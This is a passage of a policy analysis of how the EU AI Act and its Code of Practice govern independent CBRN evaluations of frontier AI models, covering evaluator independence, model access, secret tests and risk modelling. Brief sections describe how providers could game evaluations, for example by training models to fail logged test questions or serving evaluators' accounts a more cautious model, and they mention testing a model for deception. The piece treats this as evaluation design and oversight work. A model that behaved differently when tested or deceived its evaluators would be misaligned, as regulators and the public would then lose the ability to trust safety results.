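Scoring suits this field because few evaluators are completely free of ties, and a score can reflect degrees of independence. Those who design the scoring system must decide whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. If the points are simply added together, an excellent virology team that depends on one provider for its income could outrank a less experienced team with no ties. Requiring a minimum score on each criterion would prevent that, but it might mean that no team passes.

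The scores could matter to providers even if they are not binding. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. If the Office issues the scoring system as guidance, a provider that hires a low-scoring evaluator will have to explain its choice. A provider might also cite low scores to argue that it could find no qualified evaluator. The scoring does not cover experts whom the European Commission appoints, because the Commission excluded them from the workshop's subject in its invitation.

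### Experts that the Commission appoints

Separate rules for those experts are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, an expert who evaluates a model for the Commission must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, including independence from any provider of AI systems or GPAI models. Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation lists what the Commission must take into account when it judges that independence:

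- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- contracts with the provider concerned "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months;
- any earlier appointment to conduct evaluations for the Commission.

The last item is odd because working for the Commission does not make anyone dependent on a provider, and Article 3 does not explain whether such work counts for or against an evaluator.

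Each expert must also make a declaration of interest. The definition of this declaration comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the scientific panel. It covers any interest that may compromise the expert's independence or that others may reasonably perceive as doing so, including relevant circumstances of close family members. An expert whose husband works for a provider would have to declare his job.

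Before appointing an expert, the Commission assesses whether they have, or have access to, information security protocols. The expert must keep such protocols in place throughout the appointment and is bound by the EU Treaty's duty of professional secrecy. Article 3 sets no test of CBRN knowledge.

The Commission checks evaluators' competence mainly when it selects them, which it can do in three ways under Article 4. It can publish a call for expressions of interest with its own selection criteria, and may keep a list of experts from which it can later choose without another procedure. It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel. Or it can use a procurement procedure under the EU's Financial Regulation, which would let it hire an organisation such as a Lot 1 member for a particular evaluation.

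The panel is the quickest of these, but it may be short of CBRN specialists. It has 60 members serving two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, and its remit ranges from model classification to market surveillance. At least four-fifths of its members must be nationals of EU or associated EFTA countries, which leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else, including British and American biosecurity experts. To keep members from judging their own earlier work, the Commission must check whether appointing a member to evaluate a model would compromise a task the member is already doing for the panel, and reassign that task if so.

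### A worked example

Suppose the Commission opens an evaluation of Provider A's model and wants to appoint a small biosecurity firm. Eight months earlier, the firm ran paid tests for Provider B, a rival. The Commission must take that contract into account because it falls within the 12-month period, even though Provider B is not under evaluation. However, Article 3 does not oblige the Commission to reject the firm.

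The Commission could reasonably appoint the firm if the job for Provider B brought in 5% of the firm's annual income and ended with a delivered report. The appointment would be hard to defend if Provider B supplies half the firm's income and the contract is up for renewal, because a bad result for Provider A might please the firm's main client. Even if the work had ended 14 months ago, the Commission could still take it into account, since 12 months is only the minimum period it must examine.

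Provider A may submit reasoned observations about the choice, but the old contract alone would probably not get the firm removed. The observations would have to "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the firm fails the criteria, and even then the Commission "may" end the appointment but does not have to. (The removal clause apparently contains a drafting slip, since it refers to paragraph 4 of Article 3, but the provision on providers' observations is paragraph 5.) The Commission may also remove an expert who fails to protect confidential information, or whose circumstances change so much that their independence is in serious doubt. Signing a large new contract with Provider B during the evaluation could be enough to justify removing the firm.

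A stricter rule bars scientific panel members, during their term, from being employed by a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. A member who personally did the same paid tests while on the panel may already have broken this rule, and the Commission could dismiss them.

Article 3 does not cover job moves after an evaluation, so an expert could finish one and join the provider a month later. Under the same regulation, outside lawyers and technical experts who see the confidential case file on a provider's behalf must report if they go to work for that provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. That rule protects business secrets rather than impartiality, but the European Commission could easily have added a similar duty to report for evaluators.

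### Which Lot 1 members also work for providers

If the Commission automatically barred anyone with recent provider contracts, it would have very few people to choose from. An estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) puts the whole field at a few dozen organisations worldwide, across all risks and not just CBRN. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

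In 2025, SecureBio, the consortium's biology specialist, carried out pre-release assessments, expert baselining and quality control of evaluations for frontier AI companies (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*). It also licensed its tests to several of them. It supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics that companies used to filter the training data of several frontier models.

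Apart from the income, the filtering work would leave SecureBio partly judging its own product if the AI Office asked it to test one of those models. A bad result could mean that its topic lists had missed something. The licences create another problem, because a provider that already holds a test can practise on it. SecureBio also received grants from what Mueller and Donoughe call the "Foundation Model Forum", probably the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

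*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* does not mention FAR.AI's red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-5 or SecureBio's work for providers. Because it leaves these out, readers cannot conclude that SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp have no ties to providers just because it mentions none. The announcement also does not describe how the Commission checked the members for conflicts of interest.

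Financial auditing shows why evaluators need to be independent. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They cite research in which such incentives biased auditors' findings in management's favour. A large company can usually replace an auditor that has a conflict of interest, but a provider that needs a virology evaluation may not find another evaluator.

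An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still have an incentive to please them, because a company it offends may not give it access to the next model. METR, a non-profit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. According to NPR, METR disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models encourage a "cordial relationship" with the companies.

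Evaluators have tried to deal with these conflicts themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the network's founding member. SecureBio applies an expanded version to every model assessment. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is stricter, but it covers only evaluators who work inside a company. Under it, they should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on their findings. The second condition might disqualify SecureBio from an embedded role at a company that buys its licences or filter lists.

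Critics find the standard too lenient. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that funding and staff moves tie many of the Forum's twelve members to the industry they assess. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a provider from using future access as leverage. These gaps and ties create opportunities for bias but don't prove that any particular evaluation was wrong. The Commission's rules for its own experts are somewhat better. The 12-month review catches recent consulting, and an expert would presumably have to declare a pending job offer, but the rules don't address future access either.

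### Accreditation and testing by default

While the Code was still in draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, proposed that it require third-party tests by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. Evaluators have wide discretion over how they test a GPAI model, so a provider that tests its own model can choose the test and judge the result. EU law requires outside assessment for syringes and boilers, and the largest online platforms undergo external scrutiny every year. Soder and Oueslati also argued that a small firm building a product on a GPAI model can't demand proof of safety from a much larger provider, and that an independent test would supply it.

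The final Code came close to that proposal. Its 20 business days equal the proposed four weeks, but it added the exception for similarly safe models. Soder and Oueslati also wanted the AI Office to accredit the members of its Network of Evaluators, but this has not happened. With accreditation, a public body would check an evaluator's competence, independence and security before a provider hires it, so that each provider need not make its own judgement. The proposed scores would be a step in that direction. The best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, is also a step, although it does not certify evaluators.

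AI companies have preferred more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments as a complement to internal ones, to be used "where appropriate". Another objection is that the market is too small, as the UK's single-bid contract with SaferAI suggests, so a strict independence rule could reduce outside testing. If accreditation required an evaluator to have had no income from providers in the past year, SecureBio would probably fail. A provider could then hold its 20-day call, find no accredited biology evaluator, and use the Code's second exception to release its model without any outside CBRN test.

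Soder and Oueslati reply that the market is small partly because nobody has been required to buy evaluations. They argue that a firm requirement would give new organisations a reason to enter, and they want governments to help with grants, competitions and evaluation teams of their own. This seems plausible for biology, where universities and companies employ many specialists who could learn to evaluate models. It is less convincing for nuclear risk, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret and many of the experts already work for governments. Even in biology, new evaluators would take years to build a track record.

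In the meantime, the AI Office could accredit evaluators' competence and security separately for each CBRN field, and address independence through public disclosure and a few strict prohibitions. One would prohibit evaluators from testing a model whose safeguards or training data they had helped prepare. SecureBio could then still test most models, and providers would know early which models need a different evaluator.

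## Getting access to the model

Even a qualified and independent evaluator can miss a dangerous capability if the provider gives it the wrong version of the model, too few queries or too little time. External evaluators have mostly had little more access than ordinary users, sending the model questions and reading its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limited access leads to false negatives, where evaluators fail to detect a dangerous capability. It can also lead to false positives, because evaluators who can't re-run a test or see how the provider will deploy the model may overstate the risk.

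### How access changes a test result

Providers usually keep several versions of a model. The version for customers refuses many questions about weapons, and separate filters, called classifiers, block others. A low score on a virology test may therefore mean that the model is weak at virology, or only that its safeguards work. To tell which, evaluators need a "helpful-only" version, which the provider has not trained to refuse, with the filters switched off. A CBRN assessment needs scores from both versions, because the helpful-only score indicates what someone could get from the model after defeating the safeguards, and the customer version's score indicates what an ordinary user could get.

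Evaluators who start weeks before release will often receive an early snapshot, and the provider may keep training the model while they work. Charnock and colleagues warn that the released model may then differ too much from the one the evaluators tested. Evaluators can partly address this by repeating a small set of the tests on the version the provider intends to launch.

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model gives a vague reply to a question about growing a virus, its chain of thought may show that it reached the correct answer and left it out, or that it never came close. Evaluators can't rely on the chain of thought alone, because it doesn't always reflect how the model arrived at its reply. With access to the model's internals, they can also change its activations, the numbers that pass through it as it processes a prompt.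 This sometimes brings out abilities that questioning didn't reveal. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluators' own data, gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do.

Query limits matter because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it answers a hard question correctly once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing the correct answer, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A test with 300 such questions would need 900,000 queries, which a daily cap could easily rule out. If evaluators can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text, they can calculate the chance of a particular answer directly. This works well for multiple-choice questions but less well for laboratory instructions,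 because a model can phrase a correct set of instructions in countless ways.

Short time limits can also cause evaluators to miss problems. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given one to three weeks rely on existing tests and basic prompting, and often find only obvious problems. They usually lack time to design new tests or re-run failed ones. CBRN tests can take longer than other tests because specialists may have to grade long answers by hand.

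### What the Code requires

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) lists what signatories must give a model evaluation team, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to external evaluators. They must provide:

- adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its activations, its raw output scores, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message), relevant training data, test sets and past results;
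- enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods;
- enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score.

The Code sets no minimum for the number of queries or the computing budget. The 20 days, or four working weeks, are an example, not a strict minimum. A provider could defend a shorter period for a test the evaluator has already run on several similar models, but it would struggle to defend one week for a new study with human participants.

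The words "as appropriate" give providers a lot of discretion. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. It defines best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as best, so providers partly set their own standard. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match each to one of these three terms.

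| Access level | What evaluators can do | Term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Ask questions and read answers, possibly with chains of thought and a helpful-only version; minimal information | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see log-probabilities and some activations, and fine-tune on their own data; substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
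| AL3, white-box | Also see and change all activations, and set how fine-tuning adjusts the model; comprehensive information | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

AL2 is a more sensible default than AL1, which looks too weak for a full CBRN evaluation. The Code requires evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, the techniques for bringing out the most a model can do. It gives fine-tuning as an example, which AL1 does not allow. AL1 might be enough for minor updates, but many of those would need no external test because they would qualify for the Code's exception for similarly safe models.

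Deeper access carries security risks, which the Code tells signatories to take into account. For example, evaluators can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk, including model theft, stolen login details, and access that continues after an evaluation ends. The study drew on 39 experts and had support from Google, which has a commercial interest in the subject. It does not cover access by government regulators.

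Test records are themselves a hazard in CBRN work because they may contain a helpful-only model's answers to dangerous questions. Charnock and colleagues think providers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, inviting evaluators on site, and using accounts that expire automatically. The Code also allows for background checks on anyone who might be able to read or alter an unreleased model's parameters. Providers should complete those checks before the 20 days begin so that evaluators don't lose testing time to paperwork.

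### What the Commission can demand

When the Commission opens its own evaluation under Article 92 of the Act, Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation governs access, and it provides for much broader access than the Code does. The Commission may request whatever access is appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. This can include the model's weights (its parameters), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, the means to inspect and modify the system's state during use, and all levels of access that the provider's employees have. Because the regulation uses the words "not limited to", the Commission may also request other access.

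The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and set a deadline. The provider must grant access by that deadline and "without undue delay", and the AI Act allows fines for refusal. The decision may also set minimum requirements for speed and throughput (the number of queries the system can handle in a given time). An evaluator who needs 900,000 queries could ask the Commission to include a high enough rate in the decision.

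Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Whether a constraint does so depends on what is being tested. A filter that blocks chemistry questions would impede a test of the model's ability to answer questions about toxic chemicals, but it has to stay on if evaluators are testing the safeguards. Because the rule also covers non-technical constraints, a contract term requiring the provider to approve each question could count as an impediment.

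Article 2 sets no minimum length for an evaluation, so the Commission has to request the time it needs. It also does not specify whether access to weights means a copy on the Commission's computers or supervised use on the provider's. A copy would give evaluators the most freedom, but the Commission would have to protect it from theft, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. Supervised use that includes fine-tuning would probably be enough for most CBRN tests.

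### Keeping secret tests secret

The Commission may also require a provider to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This power is useful for Lot 1, whose contract calls for tests that are private to the Commission. When an evaluator runs a private test through a provider's API, every question passes through the provider's servers, and a log of those questions would give the provider a copy of the test.

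A provider with logs of the test questions could train its next model to refuse or fail them. The model's score would fall even if it could still answer slightly different questions about the same weapon. This could happen by accident, for instance if staff used the logs to improve a filter without knowing where the questions came from. The logs would also show which risk scenarios worry the Commission and contain any dangerous answers the model gave.

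Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep logs, which can help them notice a stolen password or an evaluator who misuses a model that lacks safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did there. As a compromise, the provider could record accounts and connection times while only the Commission keeps the questions and answers. This division fits the power, which extends only as far as necessary.

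Even with logs disabled, a provider that knows which account the evaluators use could give that account a more cautious version of the model. Evaluators could check for this by asking questions they don't need to keep secret through both that account and an ordinary one, then comparing the answers.

The power also applies only to access under Article 92. If the Lot 1 consortium tests a model under its ordinary contract, the Commission has to negotiate protection for the private tests or accept the provider's normal terms.

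### What providers have granted

The Future of Life Institute compared how eight AI companies treated outside testers in November 2025, based partly on the companies' survey answers. The table covers the four companies that had signed at least the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The period for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Provider and model | Outside CBRN testers | Deepest access for any tester | Longest access before release |
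|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None listed | Early snapshot through an API | About 1 week |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | SecureBio, FAR.AI, Gray Swan and the US and UK government institutes | Helpful-only version without filters | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed organisations | Questions and answers only, with filters off | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks |
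| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed testers, subjects not stated | Helpful-only version without filters | Over 5 weeks |

All four providers in the comparison gave outsiders only black-box access, without log-probabilities, activations or fine-tuning. The table shows the most time and access that any tester had, so a CBRN team may have had less. OpenAI's longest testing period was at least a week shorter than the Code's 20 business days, and Anthropic's was about three weeks shorter. Neither shortfall proves a breach, because the Code allows for shorter periods.

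Testers covered the four CBRN fields unevenly. GPT-5's testers covered biological and chemical risks, but their listed subjects did not explicitly include radiological or nuclear risks. The two outside organisations listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI and Apollo Research, studied whether the model might deceive people or pursue goals of its own.

The companies also differed on storing test data. Anthropic used API settings that prevent storage, and Google and xAI reported that they did not log or keep inputs and outputs. OpenAI offered to avoid storage on request, where technically feasible. The Code is stricter and requires the evaluator's permission for any storage.

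These providers have since released newer models, so the figures may be out of date. The clearest evidence from 2026 on access comes from cybersecurity.

### The wait for Mythos

Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. The EU still had no access in May, when IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that a Commission spokesman had promised to secure it "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Thirty members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission to call for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

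Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, but the two then spent months negotiating the type and scope of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The issues included how to guarantee secure access on the European side (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*) and how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model (heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*).

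The US government then complicated the talks by barring foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, but for a time only approved US organisations could use the model. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, though ENISA had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. Techzine adds that ENISA may use the model only for defensive purposes.

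OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with the five months ENISA waited after Anthropic first announced Mythos. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts instead from when selected partners received Mythos 5, the version ENISA later got, and puts the delay at three months. The US restriction accounts for part of that delay.

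The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic in this case, and there is no public sign that it used Article 92, which gives it the power to examine models. It might have had trouble using that power if Anthropic had not placed Mythos on the EU market. The Next Web presents the case as an early example of regulators examining models under Article 55, but that article does not give them this power.

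The Lot 1 consortium could face the same obstacles as ENISA, although ENISA does not assess CBRN risk. It too depends on a provider's consent, and it could be testing an older version of a model while a newer one is in use. A restriction on foreign nationals would exclude European virologists as well as European security experts. An Article 92 decision would not lift such a restriction, so a US provider might be unable to obey both governments' orders.

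The two sides should be able to avoid some of the delay next time by settling security terms before an urgent case arises. The Commission and ENISA are preparing a blueprint for access to advanced models. According to Techzine, it includes a secure testing platform, developed with the Joint Research Centre and due by the end of 2026. The platform would help with CBRN tests only if its security rules also cover dangerous biological and chemical answers, which require different safeguards from those used in a cybersecurity test.

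### Evaluators inside the company

Placing evaluators inside the company for longer can also avoid a negotiation before every release. The European Commission calls this embedded evaluation and has announced an online workshop on it for January 2027. Its call, published on 27 November 2026, describes qualified independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. Unlike access under Article 92, this would require the provider's agreement.

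An embedded CBRN evaluator could test successive snapshots of a model during training and ask engineers why a score had changed. It could check how much hazardous material remained in the training data after filtering, and read incident records to see how people had tried to misuse earlier models. It might also examine models that the company uses only internally and may never place on the EU market.

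The AI Office hasn't settled how access should work. It asks whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, how evaluators could widen an assessment once it has begun, and how to resolve disputes over widening it. It also asks what evaluators may publish, including whether they may disclose that a provider refused them access, and when a provider may redact or delay a report.

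The call cites as examples a GovAI white paper, a set of principles from Apollo Research, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. GovAI is a subcontractor on Lot 1, so the AI Office is drawing on one of its own contractors for ideas about how evaluators should work.

Working closely with a company gives evaluators better information but weakens their independence. Evaluators who spend a year beside a company's engineers may come to share their assumptions, or soften a finding to protect a working relationship. The AI Office raises cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators as possible safeguards. Both are hard to staff in a field with so few specialists. If two biologists from a team of six spent a year at one provider and then had to wait a year before testing a rival's models, the team would lose a third of its capacity for other providers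 for two years.

Embedded evaluators would also find it hard to keep test questions secret, because they work on the provider's systems and among its staff. They could examine the provider's training data, early snapshots and monitoring, while a separate team that never works inside the provider runs the Commission's private CBRN tests.

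## Turning CBRN threats into risk scenarios and thresholds

To estimate how much more likely an AI model makes an attack, risk modellers work out who might misuse the model, what else that person would need, and where the model's help would make a difference. A high score on a virology test isn't enough on its own to make this estimate. The Lot 1 contract begins with workshops on this kind of risk modelling.

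### The steps of a risk model

A risk model for misuse takes five steps:

1. Name an actor and the skills, money and equipment they have.
2. Divide the path from intention to harm into a few broad stages.
3. Judge at which stages an AI model could help that actor.
4. Estimate the actor's chance of completing each stage with and without the model, the number of attempts, and the harm if an attempt succeeds.
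5. Set a threshold.

A risk scenario starts with the actor because the same answer from a model helps some people more than others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the path to harm as a ladder. Every actor starts with some of the rungs, AI adds others, and the rungs still missing keep the actor from causing harm. A model that explains basic laboratory technique helps a trained virologist little and a novice more, though the novice may still be missing several rungs.

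There are far more possible scenarios than anyone can model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how SaferAI, one of the Lot 1 partners, narrows them down. SaferAI sorts scenarios by actor, target and type of attack, which gave 560 combinations in its work on cyberattacks. It then drops the implausible ones and keeps those that resemble past attacks or that AI would affect most. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this favours familiar kinds of attack, but think it acceptable when looking only 12 months ahead. The bias could matter more for CBRN risk, where there are few past attacks to learn from.

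The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the path. Narrow stages are easier for experts to judge and for evaluators to match to a particular test. But with many narrow stages, the modeller will miss some routes that a real attacker could take. Two experts estimating neighbouring stages may also picture different routes, so their combined figures describe an attack neither had in mind. Murray and colleagues keep splitting a stage until an expert can estimate it, but stop sooner if choosing how to split it would add more error than the split removes.

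### An invented example

Suppose a small group with little training attempts an attack that has four stages. All the numbers here are invented.

| Stage | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The group has to complete every stage, so its chance of success is the product of the four:

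without the model: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%

with the model: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%

The model has made success 2.5 times as likely. That factor is the new chance of success at stage 2 divided by the old one, because the other stages cancel out. Since no chance can exceed 1, help at stage 2 could raise the overall chance at most fivefold, and help at stage 1 could at most double it. A model's help hardly matters at a stage where an actor would almost certainly succeed anyway, so Murray and colleagues save effort by not estimating AI's effect on steps with a baseline chance above 85%.

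Modest help from a model at several stages can raise the total risk more than strong help at one. If the model raised each of the four chances by half, the total risk would rise by a factor of 1.5^4, or about 5.

Suppose one such attempt happens every ten years and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2 deaths a year without the model and 5 with it, though most years would have none and a rare year would have 1,000. If the model also doubled the number of attempts, the expected toll would be 10 deaths a year, five times the figure without the model.

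Running the calculation backwards gives a threshold. Suppose a regulator will accept at most 4 expected deaths a year. At one attempt every ten years, the overall chance of success must then be at most 4%, so the chance at stage 2 must be at most 0.4. Evaluators can test for that by measuring how often people complete a safe stand-in for stage 2 with the model's help. If the number of attempts doubles, the limit at stage 2 falls to 0.2, which is the level without any AI, so any help from the model that raises the chance of success would exceed the limit. The right threshold therefore depends on how often people make attempts, which evaluators can't measure by testing the model.

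### Gathering experts' estimates

Modellers can rarely get real probabilities of this kind from records, so they ask experts. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first answers alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The group then discusses the answers, each expert may revise their own, and the organisers combine the second-round answers.

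To estimate what AI adds, the organisers tie the questions to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They ask each expert to imagine a model that can reliably solve tasks only up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate the actor's chance of success at a given stage with that model's help. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty and draw a curve relating test scores to chances of success. When a new model comes out, they can estimate its effect from the curve without consulting the experts again.

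The organisers then combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. They turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every stage, multiplies the values and records the result. All the values in a single draw come from the same expert, so each result reflects one person's view of the attack. The output is a range of results with a probability for each part of the range.

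Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the threat, and Murray and colleagues expect such people to be scarcer in biology than in cybersecurity. Biology experts may also have less evidence to work from. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that credible baselines are hard to set because data are uncertain, environments vary and laboratory work depends partly on unwritten know-how.

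One answer to the shortage is to have language models play the experts. SaferAI tried this with five simulated cybersecurity specialists, whose estimates followed similar trends to those of one of two human groups. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They call the method circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that the evaluators are assessing, and note that policymakers may trust it less. Several of them, including Murray, work at SaferAI.

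Checking the estimates is harder still. Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of past incidents to compare against. The catastrophes in a CBRN model haven't happened, so the model can't be checked against records the way a flood model can. Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks, such as testing whether the result changes much when one input changes, and whether the same countermeasure helps most in separately built models.

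### Wide ranges and linked stages

The invented example used a single number for each chance. Suppose experts instead give 90% ranges for the chances with the model's help: 0.3 to 0.7 for stages 1, 2 and 4, and 0.2 to 0.6 for stage 3. The attack would succeed about 0.5% of the time if every chance were at the bottom of its range, and about 21% of the time if every chance were at the top. A simulation that treats the four uncertainties as independent would give a 90% range of roughly 2% to 10%, because all four chances are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the number of attempts and the number of deaths are each also uncertain by a factor of ten, the range for expected deaths spans a factor of about 40.

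Dependence between stages can distort the result as much as a bad estimate can. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one applies to people who have completed the earlier stages, which is how Murray and colleagues frame their questions. An expert who judges each stage in isolation may think of the average attacker instead, which makes the result wrong if attackers vary in skill.

Suppose half of all attempts come from skilled attackers, with chances of 0.8, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.8, and half from unskilled ones, with chances of 0.2, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.2. The averages are 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, as in the original example, and multiplying them gives 2%. But the skilled attackers succeed 14.6% of the time and the unskilled almost never, so the true overall rate is 7.3%.

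Suppose a model brings the unskilled attackers up to the skilled level at stage 2 only. The overall success rate rises from 7.3% to just 7.4%, because the unskilled attackers still fail at the other stages. Multiplying the averages would wrongly suggest a rise from 2% to 3.5%. If the model closed the gap at all four stages, the overall success rate would double from 7.3% to 14.6%.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified, in part because a language model's abilities tend to improve together. Modelling the links between parameters is possible but needs more numbers that nobody has. Ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be related. Murray and colleagues raise another link, which comes from the tests. If evaluators fail to bring out a model's full abilities, every estimate that relies on its scores will be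 too low, and averaging over more scenarios won't correct that.

### GovAI's model of one biological scenario

Righetti, who works at the Lot 1 subcontractor GovAI, applied this approach to real estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). In his scenario, a single person or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Attacks by states and attacks with pathogens that don't spread between people need separate models.

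The model has six parameters: how many people are in a given group, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would get past practical obstacles and the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many would then die. Righetti estimates the first four separately for biologists with a laboratory PhD, people with a science or engineering degree, and everyone else. He draws on case studies, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with similar events in other fields.

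He then supposes that an AI system crosses two thresholds. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus of a given complexity. An expert panel also judges attack plans written with the system's help to be "satisfactory". The table gives the results without further safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without such a system | With it |
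|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold. This is because most of the people added have less training in biology, and Righetti assumes that people with less training are much less likely to try.

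The ratio between the columns is probably more reliable than either column alone, because much of the uncertainty concerns things that are the same in both, such as how often an attack grows into an epidemic. The AI system might therefore still make a clear difference even though the ranges overlap and the low end with AI equals the central estimate without it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model, and their answers fit this reading. They put the yearly chance lower, at 0.1% without the system and 0.6% with it, but their ratio of six is close to Righetti's.

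Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion and notes that this would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. This links a test result to a decision, although many of the steps in between rest on judgement. A provider that accepted the estimate would have a strong reason to add safeguards, but another could use the bottom of the range to argue that the case for them was much weaker, and the model can't show which provider is right.

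### Why the four fields differ

GovAI's model gives most weight to skill and planning because those are the main obstacles in its scenario. Attackers in other CBRN fields face different obstacles, and an AI model's help matters less where the obstacle isn't a lack of information. The table describes the fields in broad terms.

| Field | What limits an attacker most | What a model's advice could change |
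|---|---|---|
| Biological | Hands-on skill and laboratory work; small amounts can multiply | Potentially a lot, if it replaces training and helps to correct failures |
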